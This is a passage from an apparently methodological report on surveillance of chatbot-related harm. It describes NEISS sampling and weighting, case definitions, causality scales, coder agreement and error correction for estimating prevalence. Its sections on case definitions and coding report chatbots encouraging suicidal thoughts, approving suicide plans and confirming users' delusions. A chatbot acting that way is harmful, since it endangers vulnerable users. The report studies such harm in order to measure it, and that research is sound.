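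Hospitals may refuse to join or later drop out, and CPSC has changed how it replaces them. Schroeder and Ault explain that between 1979 and 1996, CPSC's contractor selected alternates in advance, and recruiters approached an alternate only after repeatedly trying to persuade the original hospital. If the alternate later left, they tried the original hospital again. CPSC now recruits the nearest willing hospital in the same stratum. A hospital's chance of joining therefore depends partly on whether a neighbor refuses, and nobody can calculate the probability of a refusal in advance. The error is probably small if neighboring hospitals of similar size treat similar injuries, but a sample with these replacements doesn't meet the strict definition of a probability sample.

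### From a patient's account to a code

A patient with a cut hand tells a clerk, nurse or doctor how the injury happened, and staff write the account in the medical record. At the end of each day, a NEISS coordinator, who may work for the hospital or for CPSC, reviews the emergency department's records and picks out the injuries that meet the system's rules. According to CPSC's *The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2000), the coordinator then codes the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the body part, the location and the product involved, and adds a description of up to two lines. The system had about 900 product codes at the time, with separate ones for walk-behind and riding mowers.

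Software rejects invalid entries as the coordinator types them. CPSC staff then look for unlikely combinations, such as a one-year-old driving a riding mower, and ask the coordinator to check them. In 2000 a computer at CPSC collected the new records by telephone every night, but coordinators now submit them through a web application. Half of the records for 2023 arrived within seven days of treatment and 90% within 52 days, according to the fuller version of CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*.

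A coordinator needs about 30 seconds to review a record and two minutes to code an injury. For 2025, CPSC expected its coders to review 4.5 million records and report 1.15 million cases, including 450,000 involving consumer products. The agency estimated the total cost, including its own staff and follow-up interviews, at about $9.4 million a year, or roughly $8 per reported case.

A change in product codes can look like a change in the number of injuries. In 1994 CPSC replaced its single bicycle code with one for mountain bikes and another for all other bicycles. An analyst who kept using only the old code would have seen bicycle injuries vanish that year. Switching to only the code for other bicycles would have left out mountain bike injuries.

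### Turning cases into national estimates

CPSC adjusts the basic weights every month. If a hospital fails to report, CPSC sets its weight to zero and raises the weights of the other hospitals in its stratum. In October 1979, for example, the sample included 38 small hospitals that were still in scope, but only 25 reported. CPSC multiplied the basic weight of 102.14 by 38/25, or 1.52, which raised it to 155.26. This correction assumes that the 13 missing hospitals treated about as many injuries, on average, as the 25 that reported, so the estimate was too low if they treated more.

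CPSC does not replace sampled hospitals that close, because they represent other hospitals on the list it sampled from that will also have closed. New hospitals are not represented until CPSC updates its list and sample.

Another adjustment accounts for changes in the number of emergency visits. Suppose the sample implies 50 million visits a year to small and medium hospitals, but the latest national list shows 52 million. CPSC multiplies the weights of those hospitals by 52/50, or 1.04. It calls this the ratio adjustment. The final weight of each hospital is:

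**final weight = (N / n) × (n′ / r) × R**

N is the number of hospitals in the stratum, n the number selected, n′ the number of selected hospitals still in scope, r the number that reported that month, and R the ratio adjustment. To estimate injuries from a product, CPSC multiplies each hospital's cases by its weight and adds the results.

Raw counts and unweighted percentages can therefore mislead. With the basic weights from the 2021 sample, ten scooter injuries recorded at small hospitals represent 694 injuries nationwide, while ten recorded at very large hospitals represent 260. Small hospitals recorded half of these 20 cases but account for about 73% of the estimated injuries.

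In 2023 the hospitals reported 6,099 injuries involving toys, from which CPSC estimated 184,621 nationwide, so each reported case represented about 30 on average. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error, ran from 142,012 to 227,229. CPSC still based its 2023 estimates on the sample it introduced in 1997, so the weights in the table above do not apply to them.

Switching to a new sample can create a false trend, because different hospitals treat different mixes of injuries. CPSC therefore collected data from both the old and new samples throughout 2024. Each had 77 participating hospitals, and 69 hospitals belonged to both. Analysts can compare the two sets of estimates for that year and adjust the older figures to match the new sample. After an earlier change of sample, similar adjustments slightly raised past estimates for skateboard injuries and slightly lowered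 those for soccer.

### Why thousands of cases can give an uncertain estimate

The published interval is nine times as wide as it would have been if the 6,099 toy injuries had been independent of one another (about 180,000 to 189,000). The cases are clustered because CPSC samples hospitals and then records every eligible injury in them. A second sample would contain different hospitals, and the estimate would change with the number of toy injuries they treated.

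As a simplified example, suppose four hospitals in one stratum each have a weight of 50 and together report 40 cases, so the estimate is 2,000 injuries. If the hospitals report 8, 9, 11 and 12 cases, Schroeder and Ault's formula for sampling error gives an interval of about 1,640 to 2,360. If they report 4, 6, 8 and 22, the estimate is still 2,000, but the interval widens to between 400 and 3,600, because more than half of the estimate now comes from one hospital that another sample might have missed.

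The 2023 toy estimate is about as precise as one from 72 independent cases. Unequal weights account for some of the lost precision, but differences between hospitals probably account for most of it. CPSC could narrow the interval much more by recruiting new hospitals than by collecting more cases at the ones it has.

Firearm injuries are likely to cluster even more than toy injuries. According to NEISS records, about 70% of nonfatal firearm injuries in the 1990s came from assaults, and violent crime is usually concentrated in certain cities and neighborhoods. A trauma center near such a neighborhood could supply a large share of the recorded cases, so the national estimate could change sharply if that hospital joined or left the sample.

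CPSC measures this uncertainty with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. For toys it was 12% in 2023, up from 6% in 1998, when CPSC estimated 147,994 injuries. Having fewer participating hospitals can explain only part of the increase, and some of it may be chance because the coefficient is itself an estimate. If two years' estimates were independent and both had a coefficient of 12%, toy injuries would have to rise by about 40% before an analyst could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. NEISS can detect somewhat smaller changes because it mostly keeps the same hospitals from year to year.

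### Finding out what happened

A two-line description rarely explains why an injury occurred, so CPSC sometimes collects more information. For about a month around the Fourth of July, coordinators record the type of firework involved in each fireworks injury. For other products, CPSC selects cases for follow-back investigations, in which staff interview the victim or a witness by telephone or visit the scene. If CPSC selects these cases at random, it can weight the interviews to estimate how many injuries nationwide happened in a particular way.

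These investigations have led to changes in products. An early study of power mowers found that many people were hurt clearing the discharge chute by hand while the blade was still turning. CPSC then required walk-behind mowers made after July 1, 1982 to stop the blade when the user releases the handle. Later studies found a significant decline in injuries from these mowers. The decline is consistent with the standard having worked, but NEISS counts injuries without adjusting for hours of mowing, so a change in how much people used the mowers could also have contributed.

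CPSC also studied falls and other accidents on public playgrounds in 1988. Falls to the ground accounted for about 60% of the injuries and about 90% of the most serious ones, so attention turned to the surface under the equipment. Investigators followed up about 600 of the cases used to estimate that there were 588,000 bicycle injuries in 1991. Victims most often blamed an uneven surface. A few hundred interviews were enough to identify the main patterns because the cases came from a statistical sample.

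Follow-back has since become harder to rely on. CPSC now selects about 7,000 NEISS cases a year, reaches 1,025 of the people involved and completes 750 investigations, or 11% of the cases selected. It also selects about 4,000 cases from news stories, complaints, death certificates and other sources, and completes 2,950 of them, or 74%. The rate is probably lower for NEISS cases because their records arrive without names, while complaints come with a name and address, and police or coroners can help with deaths.

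The cases that are easiest to investigate are the least representative. CPSC can adjust its weights for people it fails to interview, but if only 11% take part, the results depend heavily on the assumption that the other 89% had similar accidents. People who moved, distrust the government or were using a product carelessly may be harder to reach and have different accidents.

### What NEISS misses

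Coders miss some injuries even in participating hospitals. In 1997 CPSC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a three-month test at 21 hospitals to see whether NEISS could cover all injuries, not just those involving consumer products. At six of the hospitals, CDC researchers searched the records independently and found 593 injuries, of which the NEISS coders had identified 490 (82.6%). Quinlan, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Feasibility of Expanding NEISS to Monitor Nonfatal Injuries*, point out that the coders had twice their usual number of cases and no extra help.

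If coders everywhere caught only 82.6% of injuries, the true total would be about 21% higher than the estimate. The weights can't correct for this because they account for hospitals outside the sample, not for cases missed at sampled hospitals. Still, a system that catches about five injuries in six is far more complete than voluntary reporting of drug side effects, which misses a median of 94%. The 82.6% figure comes from only six hospitals and covers all injuries, so the rate for injuries involving consumer products may be different.

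Coders also have to agree about what happened. In the same pilot, the coders and the CDC researchers agreed on how to classify all injuries to occupants of motor vehicles in traffic, but only 76.2% of injuries from overexertion. A car crash is easy to recognize in a medical record, while a strained back may have several plausible causes.

NEISS covers only people who go to an emergency department. It misses those who treat themselves or see their own doctor, and most people who die before reaching a hospital. It is also poorly suited to slow harms, such as hearing loss from a noisy tool, because they seldom send anyone to an emergency department.

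A recorded product was involved in the injury but did not necessarily cause it. If a child trips over a toy truck and breaks a wrist, coders may record a toy injury even if the truck had no defect. The largest category in 2023 was home structures and construction materials, with about 3.9 million injuries, including injuries in which no part of the building was faulty. Coders also depend on what staff wrote down, and staff are more likely to mention a saw than a chatbot.

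NEISS also doesn't measure exposure. CPSC estimated that sports injuries among Americans aged 65 and over rose 54%, from 34,400 in 1990 to 53,000 in 1996. That age group grew more slowly, so injuries per person rose. But NEISS doesn't record how many hours older people spent cycling, skiing or exercising, so it can't show whether sport became more dangerous for them.

CPSC has always used other sources alongside the sample. It still collects news stories, death certificates, coroners' reports and consumer complaints, which together contribute more than 525,000 cases a year. In a 2014 article in a publication of the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, CPSC calls its two kinds of data "anecdotal and statistical". The anecdotal reports help it find deaths and unusual hazards that a sample of hospitals could easily miss.

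### The move to automatic records

After the 1997 pilot, CPSC and CDC expanded NEISS in 2000 to cover all injuries, including assaults, drug reactions and suicide attempts. This All Injury Program ended in 2025 after staff and budget cuts at CDC. Hospitals learned it was ending in an email on April 11, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. A source told Reuters that NEISS would lose between 20% and 65% of its data. CPSC's plans for 2025 suggest a loss near the top of that range, since about 700,000 of the expected 1.15 million cases belonged to the program. Those 700,000 included about 38,000 cases of self-inflicted violence, a category relevant to harm from chatbots.

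CPSC plans to replace manual coding altogether. In July 2026 it announced NEISS-Remodel, or NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. Hospitals will send electronic health records to KONZA Health, a contractor in Kansas, which will filter them automatically and pass selected data to CPSC. The agency will use AI to check the data and look for patterns that suggest a new hazard. *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Burr & Forman, puts KONZA's five-year contract at up to $15.9 million.

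CPSC argues that the old system is slow, labor-intensive and too small. About 70 of more than 5,000 hospitals take part, and 14 states have no participating hospitals. NEISS-R would include 100 hospitals across all 50 states. The agency expects this to improve its estimates and help it spot rare and regional hazards sooner.

The precision of a national estimate depends mainly on how many hospitals are in the sample, not on what share of all hospitals they make up, so the argument about size is weaker than it sounds. Other things being equal, an increase from 70 hospitals to 100 would narrow the confidence intervals by about 16%. It would also do little for the rarest hazards. At the average weight for toys in 2023, a defect that sends 100 people a year to emergency departments would produce about three cases in the sample, and perhaps four or five with 100 hospitals. Automatic transfer could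 help more by delivering records sooner, since a tenth of them now take longer than 52 days. Wider coverage would also help with products that people use mainly in a few states, such as snowmobiles.

The privacy dispute concerns how much information leaves the hospital. Under the old system, the coordinator reads the full record but sends CPSC no names, birth dates or addresses. CPSC asks for a patient's identity only for follow-back, in fewer than 1% of cases. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reported that a CPSC official had told hospitals to give KONZA identifiable information on all their emergency patients. The agency wanted records of most injuries, including suicide attempts and reactions to childhood vaccines, and KONZA had described participation as mandatory.

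Twelve Democratic lawmakers asked CPSC to suspend the project in a letter of September 3 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They saw no reason to collect every patient's name and address when NEISS had worked for decades without them. US health privacy law generally stops protecting records once they leave a hospital or other covered organization. The lawmakers also noted that KONZA's proposed contract said it would keep the data for 30 days, while CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, had said up to six months for some contact details. They complained that CPSC had skipped the public consultation the law requires.

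Feldman had already answered some of these objections in an August interview with the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, reported in Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). Feldman said KONZA would send only the information CPSC needs and would hold contact details in a separate, smaller dataset for the rare cases that CPSC wants to investigate. Feldman defended collecting data on self-harm by saying that CPSC wants to know, for example, how many carbon monoxide poisonings are intentional. Feldman also said participation would remain voluntary, and CPSC blamed errors in a slide presentation for the claim that hospitals had to join.

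Some critics support the aim but not the method. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comment Letter on Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities* (2026) endorses better surveillance but asks CPSC to collect only the minimum it needs. In *Modernization or Misstep?* (2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, Griffin calls NEISS a model for other countries but warns that CPSC has told the public too little about the system replacing it. Four Democratic lawmakers later asked CPSC to pause the rollout, according to a November update to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026).

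Investigators need names and telephone numbers to interview victims, and they reach only 15% of the NEISS patients they select. They might reach more if a contractor held contact details in advance. But hospitals that object to sharing those details on privacy grounds may refuse to join, and their patients may differ from those at hospitals that agree.

It is unclear whether the 100 hospitals in NEISS-R will be a probability sample. CPSC promised a "more geographically balanced sample" but did not explain in its announcement how it would select the hospitals. A random draw of 100 hospitals that ignored state borders would be unlikely to include one from every state, because the smallest states have so few. CPSC could still select hospitals at random within each state or region and weight them accordingly. If it instead recruited willing hospitals until every state had one, the sample would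 cover more of the country, but each hospital's chance of selection would be unknown.

CPSC told Nextgov/FCW that it plans to work only with hospitals connected to TEFCA, a national network for exchanging health records. Hospitals outside the network would have no chance of selection, so the sample would directly represent only those inside it. Making estimates for the whole country would require assuming that connected and unconnected hospitals treat similar injuries. That might be reasonable if nearly all hospitals were connected, but less so if the unconnected ones were mostly small and rural.

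The change in coding could also disrupt trends. A computer that filters records by diagnosis will miss different injuries than a human coder does, so the number of recorded injuries could rise or fall in 2027 even if the actual number stayed the same. CPSC could measure this effect by running both systems in the same hospitals for a year, as it did with its two samples in 2024, and by having researchers check the filter against full records, as they checked the coders in 1997. CPSC did not commit to either in its July announcement.

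## Defining and coding a case

When a hospital record describes a cut from a lawn mower, a NEISS coder can usually tell what happened, when, and which product to enter. An overdose after months of conversation with a chatbot is harder to code. The chatbot leaves no mark on the body, the harm may have built up too slowly to have a date, and the patient may already have been ill. The case definition has to settle how to handle these problems in advance, because coders who handle them differently will get different totals from the same records.

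These difficulties are common in the accounts that the Human Line Project collected. Morrin and colleagues found that only 86 of the 185 accounts included a date for the start of the harm. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that recorded it. About a third of accounts included an earlier mental illness. The clinicians suspected a new illness in 45% of accounts and the worsening of an existing one in 11%.

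It makes sense to include patients who were already ill and to record whether each case is a new illness or a worsening of an old one. People with a psychiatric history may be the ones a chatbot harms most, and NEISS counts a fall from a ladder even if the patient already had bad balance.

### Unit, outcome and time window

The analyst must first choose a unit, which could be a conversation, a person or an event such as an overdose. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and the researchers confirmed that 69 messages, from at most 19 people, expressed suicidal thoughts. A health service planning treatment needs to count people, while a company comparing two models may prefer to count conversations. Hospitals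 record events, and one patient may have several in a year.

The definition must also state whether a dangerous reply counts as a case or whether someone has to be hurt. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One scale measured the potential to distort a user's beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048%. The researchers think the lower figure is probably an undercount, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

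Severity scales need a separate code for missing information. MIT's scale for AI incidents has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, but "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. Morrin's clinicians instead chose between "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" and "explicitly absent". Their method suits hospital records better, because a note that doesn't mention chatbots isn't evidence that the patient didn't use one.

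A time window sets the longest allowed gap between chatbot use and the harm. US rules on automated cars require a crash report only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A window that short would not work for delusions that develop over months, but a long window includes cases where use and harm coincided by chance. If 40% of adults used a chatbot in any given month, about 40% of adults treated for self-harm would have used one in the previous month even if chatbots had no effect. The window also needs a fixed end point. The date of first treatment is more practical than the date of onset, which fewer than half of the Human Line accounts gave.

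### Two questions about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues combine most of these choices in a single question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject (S) is whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity (O) is what exposes them, the risk event (R) is the harm to count, and the timeframe (T) is the period of observation. They call this format SORT and modeled it on PICO, which doctors use to frame questions about treatments.

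Their own question about self-harm, which they used to estimate a trend, counts bad replies. The other question in this table counts injured people.

| | Bad replies | Injured people |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | US residents who use chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The person discusses suicide or self-harm with a chatbot |
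| Risk event | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | The person receives emergency treatment for self-harm, or dies by suicide, within 30 days |
| Timeframe | One calendar year | One calendar year |

Suppose Anna has 20 conversations in which the chatbot encourages her suicidal thoughts, but she never hurts herself. Ben has one such conversation and takes an overdose the next day. Carla also takes an overdose, a week after a chatbot urged her to call a crisis line. Counting bad replies gives 21 cases, while counting injured people gives two, Ben and Carla. A safeguard that prevented every bad reply would bring the first count to zero but might not have prevented either overdose.

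A very narrow question may match almost no cases. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of chatbot-assisted suicides among teenagers, which would exclude adults and anyone who survived. They track cases that match only part of the question and suggest revising it if these greatly outnumber full matches.

### How strong is the link to the chatbot?

Carla meets the definition of an injured person because she overdosed, although the chatbot may have helped her. A surveillance system therefore also needs to grade how strongly the evidence connects each case to the chatbot. Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, the illness often has other possible causes.

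Two methods for judging whether a drug caused a harm are in wide use. In the method from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), an expert weighs the whole case and chooses "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". Two more categories cover cases that await further information and cases that nobody can assess. With the Naranjo scale, from 1981, the expert assigns points to the answers to ten questions and adds them up. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, publishes the scale's questions and instructions.

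Imagine that the scale is applied to a woman with long-standing depression who began to have suicidal thoughts after she started using a chatbot, and who died by suicide three months later:

| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Chatbot equivalent | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 / 0 | Detailed published cases | +1 |
| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Harm began after use began | +2 |
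| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 / 0 | Symptoms eased without the chatbot | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 / −1 | Symptoms returned with use | 0 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / +2 | Illness, bereavement, drug use | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | None | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | None | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | Worse in weeks of heavier use | 0 |
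| Did a similar drug cause it before? | +1 / 0 | Similar crisis during earlier use | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 / 0 | Medical or coroner's record | +1 |

Her total is 3, which makes the link "possible". But under the instructions, a risk factor is not an alternative cause. A coder who treated her depression as a risk factor, and who had thoroughly ruled out other explanations, would give +2 instead of −1 on that question, raising the total to 6 and the link to "probable". This judgment about depression is likely to recur in many chatbot cases, so the coding rules need to settle it.

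A death can hardly ever be rated "definite". The person can't stop and restart the chatbot, and two other questions don't apply, so the highest possible total is 8. The instructions allow an exception for well-known causal links, but chatbots have no established link to suicide. Survivors could in theory score higher, but asking someone to resume the conversations that preceded a suicide attempt would be unethical.

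A simpler scale for chatbots could have three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The person used a chatbot within the time window | A line in the medical record, or a statement by the person or a relative |
| Involved | The conversations dealt with the harm before it happened | A dated transcript, or a detailed account from someone who read it |
| Probably contributed | The replies made the harm more likely, and other causes do not explain it as well | The transcript, the medical history and an interview, which together connect particular replies to what the person did |

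Coders would also need an "unassessable" grade for records with too little detail and a temporary grade for cases awaiting a follow-back investigation. Most hospital records could justify only a grade of "mentioned", if they referred to a chatbot at all. Publishing a separate total for each grade would stop readers from assuming that a chatbot caused the injury in every case that mentions one.

A transcript alone can establish involvement but not contribution. Suppose two men describe the same suicide plan to a chatbot, receive the same approving reply and take an overdose that night. The first had bought the pills and written a note the day before, while the second was undecided and had tried to phone a friend. Their transcripts are identical, but the reply may have changed nothing for the first man and been decisive for the second. One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died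 by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The timing establishes involvement, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Medical records and interviews better inform the judgment but cannot make it certain, because no one can observe what would have happened that night without the chatbot. Comparing large groups of users may show how many cases would not have happened without it, but not which ones.

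Graded scales can also be less consistent than they look. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced raters assessed 48 suspected drug reactions at South African hospitals. Pairs of raters chose the same grade in 71% of cases with the WHO-UMC system, but in only 46% with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo scale. The Liverpool tool's developers had reported high agreement. Detailed questions did not help when raters were unsure how to answer them. One rater also favored "probable" and another "unlikely", whichever method they used.

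According to LiverTox, the developers of the Naranjo scale reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases. Two reviewers who later applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries reached only 0.17. A scale for chatbot harm would therefore need testing by people who did not design it. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), four judges assessed 44 cases with ten methods, and their verdicts varied with the method.

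### Coding manuals and double coding

A coding manual turns the case definition into instructions that different people can apply the same way. Moore and colleagues built theirs by reading chat logs, listing 53 possible codes and reducing them to 28. Each code has a description and up to 12 examples, with reasons why each one fits or doesn't. One code covers users who express suicidal thoughts, and another covers chatbots that provide help with self-harm. In each of three rounds, the team coded sample messages, discussed disagreements and rewrote the instructions. Role-play was a recurring problem because a message about wanting to die may belong to a character in a story.

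Double coding, in which two people code the same record independently, shows whether the manual works. Morrin's clinicians worked in pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. Before that step, their agreement varied widely:

| Item | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
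| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| New mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Percent agreement alone can mislead when a harm is rare. So few accounts described harm to others that two coders who rarely recorded it would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. The actual coders agreed 93.5% of the time, which is only 27% of the possible improvement over chance.

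The clinicians agreed most on deaths, self-harm and hospital admissions, which are concrete events. They agreed less on what the chatbot had done or whether an illness was new. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the accounts were often too brief to show how firmly a person held a belief. A better manual can't add that detail, but a follow-back interview might. The third clinician's decision gives each case a single answer, which may still be wrong.

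### Language models as coders

Paying people to read hundreds of thousands of messages is too expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model apply the coding manual. Moore and colleagues had a Gemini model score how well each message fitted each code, from 0 to 10. They usually counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but to reduce false alarms they raised the threshold to 9 for codes about harm. They compared the model's answers with those of human coders on 560 messages. Agreement between the model and the human majority (kappa 0.566) was close to agreement among the human coders (0.613).

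For the most sensitive codes, two researchers also read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). This check removed false alarms from the counts but could not recover messages the model had missed, and the strict cutoff probably made the model miss more.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that a language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The average kappa for whether database entries matched their chatbot question was 0.81 between the model and the human raters and 0.68 among the humans. Because they had only four human raters, they treat this as a basic check, not proof of equal quality. One rater matched the model perfectly, which made them suspect that the model's answers had leaked. The comparison covered only which entries matched, not the model's estimates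 of how many people each entry described, which had inflated the 2025 total.

Some measures of agreement are too lenient to be informative. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, a coder who rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases, and would also score above 95% if those were rare in the test set. Before the main model rated any conversations, a cheaper one screened out those that seemed irrelevant, including just over 10% of those with moderate or severe ratings.

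Judging causes may be harder for language models than recognizing content. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, had four AI agents gather evidence on 1,562 pairs of drugs and suspected reactions. A junior assessor converted the evidence into Naranjo scores. The final grades matched the expert reference in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Kappa was only 0.269 on whether other causes could explain the reaction, the question that would decide many chatbot cases. Even these figures may overstate agreement, because the junior assessor had also drafted the reference scores.

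### Correcting for coding errors

Coding errors do not simply cancel out, especially when a harm is rare. A coder's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged group contains the true cases that the coder caught plus the non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

**observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

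Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

**observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)**

The analyst then subtracts (1 − specificity) from both sides and divides:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the correction fails if the coder flags non-cases at the same rate as true cases, because the denominator is then zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers, using error rates estimated from a human-labeled sample.

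Suppose that 0.15% of a million users discuss suicidal plans with a chatbot in a given week, and that a coder has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It catches 1,200 of the 1,500 true cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people. The observed share is therefore about 0.22%, and 45% of the flagged users are false alarms, even though the coder is right about 999 non-cases in every 1,000. The correction recovers the true share:

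**(0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%**

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. Someone who checked the coder against 1,000 known non-cases would expect one false alarm but could easily find none, which would put the estimate at 0.27%, or two, which would put it at 0.02%. Three would make the estimate negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes negative estimates as a frequent problem and warns against treating error rates as if they were known exactly. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less here. If the analyst assumed a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 0.17%.

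Edwards and colleagues give a real example from an East African survey, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for misclassification reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in another study.

When a harm is rare, it often takes less work to have people read every flagged case, as Moore and colleagues did for suicidal thoughts. In the example above, reviewers would read about 2,200 flagged cases and confirm 1,200. Dividing 1,200 by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated total of 1,500 cases, without using the specificity. But sensitivity is hard to measure, because only about one in 3,300 unflagged users is a missed case.

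Error rates also depend on whether the unit is a message or a person. If a coder wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, its specificity per message is 99.99%. Among users who each write 1,000 harmless messages, it will flag about 10% at least once if its mistakes are independent. An analyst who counts people therefore can't use error rates measured on messages. Heavy users will also look more troubled than they are, because the coder has more chances to flag them wrongly.

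Comparisons between products or model versions can also mislead, because a coder may read one chatbot's style more accurately than another's. Suppose two chatbots both have a true share of 0.15%, and the coder's specificity is 99.9% for the first and 99.8% for the second. If the analyst uses 99.9% for both, the corrected share for the second will be about 0.27%, almost twice the true figure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' results with the same error rates can even reverse a comparison between them. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions and were much better at recognizing correct answers from one model than from the other. In one comparison, the corrected results favored the less accurate model with high confidence. An analyst who wants to know whether a new chatbot is safer than the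 old one therefore needs a sample of human-coded conversations from each.

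## Sampling hospitals, crisis services and death records

The closest equivalent of NEISS for chatbots would sample the places where harmed people arrive, such as emergency departments, and count the cases that meet the definition. Much of what this needs already exists, including lists of hospitals and methods for weighting them. The main obstacle is that the records may not mention chatbots. Doctors nearly always ask how a patient cut a hand, but they have little reason to ask about chatbots when they treat an overdose. If no one asks, even a perfect sample of hospitals could yield an estimate close to zero.

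### Where harmed people arrive

Each kind of service sees different harms and keeps different records:

| Service | Harms it sees | List to sample from | What staff usually write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Self-harm, overdoses, sudden effects of bad medical advice | Nearly complete list of hospitals | Injury, method and treatment, with a short account of the cause |
| Psychiatric services | Delusions, mania, eating disorders, suicidal thoughts | Good where one public service treats most patients, poor where care is scattered | Long notes over many visits |
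| Crisis lines | Suicidal thoughts, often before any injury | List of centers, but callers may be anonymous and call repeatedly | Brief notes on risk and what was done |
| Poison centers | Overdoses, misuse of medicines and chemicals | List of centers, but only cases someone calls about | Substance, dose, symptoms and whether it was deliberate |
| Death investigations | Suicides and other unexpected deaths | Nearly complete register of deaths | Cause and method, sometimes messages found on a phone |

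Emergency departments are the best place to start for self-harm, because the sampling frame is good and the event has a date, but they are much worse for delusions. The NEISS All Injury Program, which ended in 2025, counted self-harm but excluded visits for psychological harm alone, according to CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data*. The program would not have counted a man whose family brought him in because he believed a chatbot had chosen him as a prophet, unless he was also hurt. It also excluded patients who died on arrival or during treatment, so deaths need a separate source.

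Crisis lines may hear from people who never go to a hospital, but they can count contacts more easily than individual people. One teenager could call a crisis line twice, take an overdose that is reported to a poison center, and then go to an emergency department. Adding the services' totals would count that teenager four times. Few people seek help from any of these services for dependence or fraud, so measuring those harms requires surveys of the public.

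### Searching existing notes

The easiest remedy is to search notes that clinicians have already written. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and two colleagues did this for the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Their denominator was the 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the service between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. Staff entered 10.7 million notes in that period. The researchers searched them for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "ChatGBT". They had asked ChatGPT to suggest the variants.

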